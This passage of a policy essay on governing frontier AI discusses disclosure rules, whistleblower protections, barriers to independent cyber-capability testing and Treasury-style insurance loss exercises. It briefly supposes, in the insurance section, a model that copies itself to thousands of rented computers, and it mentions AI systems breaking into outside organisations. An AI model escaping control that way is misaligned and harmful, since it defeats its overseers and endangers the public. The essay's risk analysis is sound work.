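One of those comparisons is with the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should draw on developers' knowledge but have outsiders check it, an approach they call "trust but verify". They recommend disclosure rules, protection for whistleblowers and independent testers, and a system for reporting harm, but they don't endorse any particular bill.

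Historical comparisons are weaker evidence than they may seem, because writers choose which cases to cite. The warnings about tobacco and oil were right. Winter and Bullock prefer cases in which regulation went badly, such as nuclear power and a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete.

The two works draw opposite lessons from the early internet. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach looks good in hindsight, while Bommasani and colleagues describe a missed chance to make the network secure. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day, and the weaknesses it exposed remained long afterwards. Both lessons can be right, since the first is about rules for businesses and the second is about technical design. Together they suggest acting early on whatever will be hard to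 change later, such as how developers secure their models, and waiting longer to make rules about how people use them.

### Objections from both sides

Newsom has since moved towards regulation. In September, after AI systems had broken into outside organisations, he ordered safety rules that, according to LAist, revived parts of the vetoed bill. Evidence was available by then, but much of it came from incidents rather than from a system designed to collect it.

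Others want to go much further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27, a California bill introduced on 7 December. It would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for research on their successors. It could also let the state limit how fast AI improves. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz now thinks AI that improves itself could be less than a year away. In the example's terms, the estimates of both p and x have risen.

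Winter and Bullock argue that people who favour strict rules should also support information-gathering, partly because it is more politically realistic. In April they wrote that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. By December, California legislators had introduced a separate bill for an outright moratorium. The bill is still far from passing, but its introduction weakens the political argument for information-gathering.

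A more serious weakness is that radical optionality doesn't specify when to stop preparing and start regulating. A reader made this point in response to a shorter version of the argument by Bullock (2026). The longer essay recommends rules that take effect when a trigger occurs, but proposes no triggers. It also leaves out broader emergency powers because governments can abuse them. A government that followed the advice might therefore learn of a dangerous model within days and still have no legal way to stop it.

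Libertarian critics, by contrast, worry that an agency with new powers and staff may look for reasons to use them. Clark, in the newsletter *Import AI 456*, agrees with all the recommendations but warns that a determined government can turn a mild power into a far more forceful one. Another of Bullock's readers noted that, since a Supreme Court ruling in June, the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. But duties to report information are harder to abuse than powers to block a release, which is a reason to create the reporting duties first.

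Jack Clark works at Anthropic, and people may be suspicious when a developer is enthusiastic about a plan to regulate developers. The plan spares companies most costs in the short term. When the Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report regularly to the Commerce Department, none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

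Companies have been less willing to accept stronger measures. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Companies can also gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to US agencies, calls this "information capture".

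The criticism that radical optionality suits industry holds for vague disclosure rules and indefinite delay, but much less for audits, whistleblower protections and skilled officials. One way to judge a reporting rule is by whether it makes companies disclose anything they would rather keep private.

### Who holds the facts

No single organisation could fill in a whole threat model.

| Holder | What it knows | Why the information is hard to get |
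|---|---|---|
| AI developers | What their models can do, how often safeguards fail, how staff use unreleased models | Disclosure can help rivals or lead to lawsuits |
| Intelligence agencies and police | Who wants to attack, with what skills and money | Sharing it can expose sources |
| Insurers | What past losses cost and which clients had good defences | Claims rarely show whether AI played a part |
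| Defenders, such as water companies and hospitals | Failed attacks, repair times, whether staff can work without computers | Admitting weakness is embarrassing and may attract attackers |
| Independent researchers | How much AI helps people in controlled trials, and whether developers' results hold up | They often need developers' permission and equipment |

Current AI laws mostly cover the first row. The state laws in California and New York require developers to report certain incidents and to publish safety frameworks like those that leading companies already produced voluntarily. The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more detail, but most of it goes to the AI Office instead of the public. Winter and Bullock think sensitive reports should go to the federal government, because states generally lack the means to protect and use them. No federal law requires such reports.

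Whistleblowers can reveal what a company left out of its reports, but their legal protection has large gaps. California law protects employees who report a breach of the law. SB 53 also protects warnings about catastrophic risks, but only from staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" them. Late amendments narrowed this group, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer outside the safety team who saw a model behaving dangerously might have no protection if the company had broken no law. Similarly, EU rules have since August protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but generally not people who report dangers that break no law.

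A dangerous act may well be legal. Winter and Bullock note that releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public without warning would probably not have broken any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would protect employees who tell a government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety. American railway workers already have comparable protection when they report a hazard.

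### Five obstacles to independent evidence

Independent researchers are supposed to check what developers report. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper based on consultations in ten countries, identifies five obstacles to such work on AI and cyberattacks:

- Researchers do not share an approach to modelling risk. Cybersecurity specialists reason from recorded incidents and AI safety specialists from abilities that models may soon have, and there is no agreed baseline for how much AI changes what an attacker can do.
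- Nobody can reliably reproduce the tests. They still depend largely on artificial exercises that models soon master, and no standard defines adequate evidence.
- Developers decide who can study their best models and see how those models behave under attack, and they can withdraw that access. Some governments are making access compulsory, but mainly for regulators and the evaluators they choose.
- Realistic tests need a lot of computing power, which few outsiders have.
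- The work requires people who understand both machine learning and practical security, and AI companies pay them more.

The shortage of computing power could mislead a government most, because it consistently leads testers to underestimate what models can do. Models do better when testers can spend more on each attempt. If a university with a small budget finds that a model cannot break into a realistic network, the model may have failed because the budget was too small, but an official could still be reassured by the result.

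Research funding is also slow. One American philanthropic funder told the Paris Peace Forum that payment comes, at best, about five months after a call for proposals. By early 2026, the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months in late 2025. At that rate, the tasks would double in length before the researchers received any money. A government could shorten the delay by approving research teams in advance and paying them as soon as a new model appeared.

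Public agencies do not fill the gap. In the United States, CAISI evaluates models but does not fund outside research, and the NSA's benchmarking results are classified. Germany's new AI security institute and Japan's AI safety institute also test models without paying outsiders to do so. According to the white paper, the problem is less a lack of money than how funders allocate it. This explanation is convincing for the first two obstacles, but computing power and specialists' salaries cost money however well funders coordinate.

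### Asking insurers to price an imaginary disaster

Insurers usually use past losses to price risks. According to EconoFact, they often doubt they can cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data on incidents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that NIST build a database of AI incidents, modelled on the aviation industry's system for reporting safety problems. This would help insurers price common losses, but not a disaster that has never happened.

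Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, thinks officials could learn about such disasters by requiring insurers to estimate the cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), which he wrote with Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, describes how the US Treasury does this for terrorism. Under a programme created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government shares the losses from very large attacks with private insurers. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed description of an imagined attack and asks insurers to estimate what they and the government would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

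In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and assumes that cloud services return within a week. Insurers then estimate property damage, lost business and disability claims. In an earlier scenario involving nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year.

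A version for AI could present insurers with scenarios such as the attack on a water company from the UK's risk register, or a model that had copied itself to thousands of rented computers. Carpenter and colleagues admit that AI disasters could be global and set off further disasters, so the exercise might have to grow until it barely resembled the original. But they argue that damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic is similar whether or not AI helped to cause it, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in late 2001.

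Even a successful exercise would answer only one of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. The Treasury decides what goes wrong, and the insurers estimate the consequences. Intelligence agencies and technical specialists would have to estimate how likely the event is. A large loss estimate without a probability could increase exaggerated fears of AI as easily as calm them, though Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to calm them.

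Estimates of insured losses also leave out harm that no policy covers. If insurers excluded AI from their policies, their expected payments would fall even if the expected damage did not. An AI exercise should therefore include estimates of total losses as well as insured ones, and separate estimates of deaths and injuries.

Asking insurers to price each scenario twice, with and without a particular defence, would be even more useful. Suppose they estimated that an attack that cut off the water supply would cause £900 million of damage if staff could not run the plant by hand, and £300 million if they could. If the chance of such an attack were 5%, being able to run the plant by hand would reduce the expected damage by £30 million, which officials could compare with the cost of training the staff.
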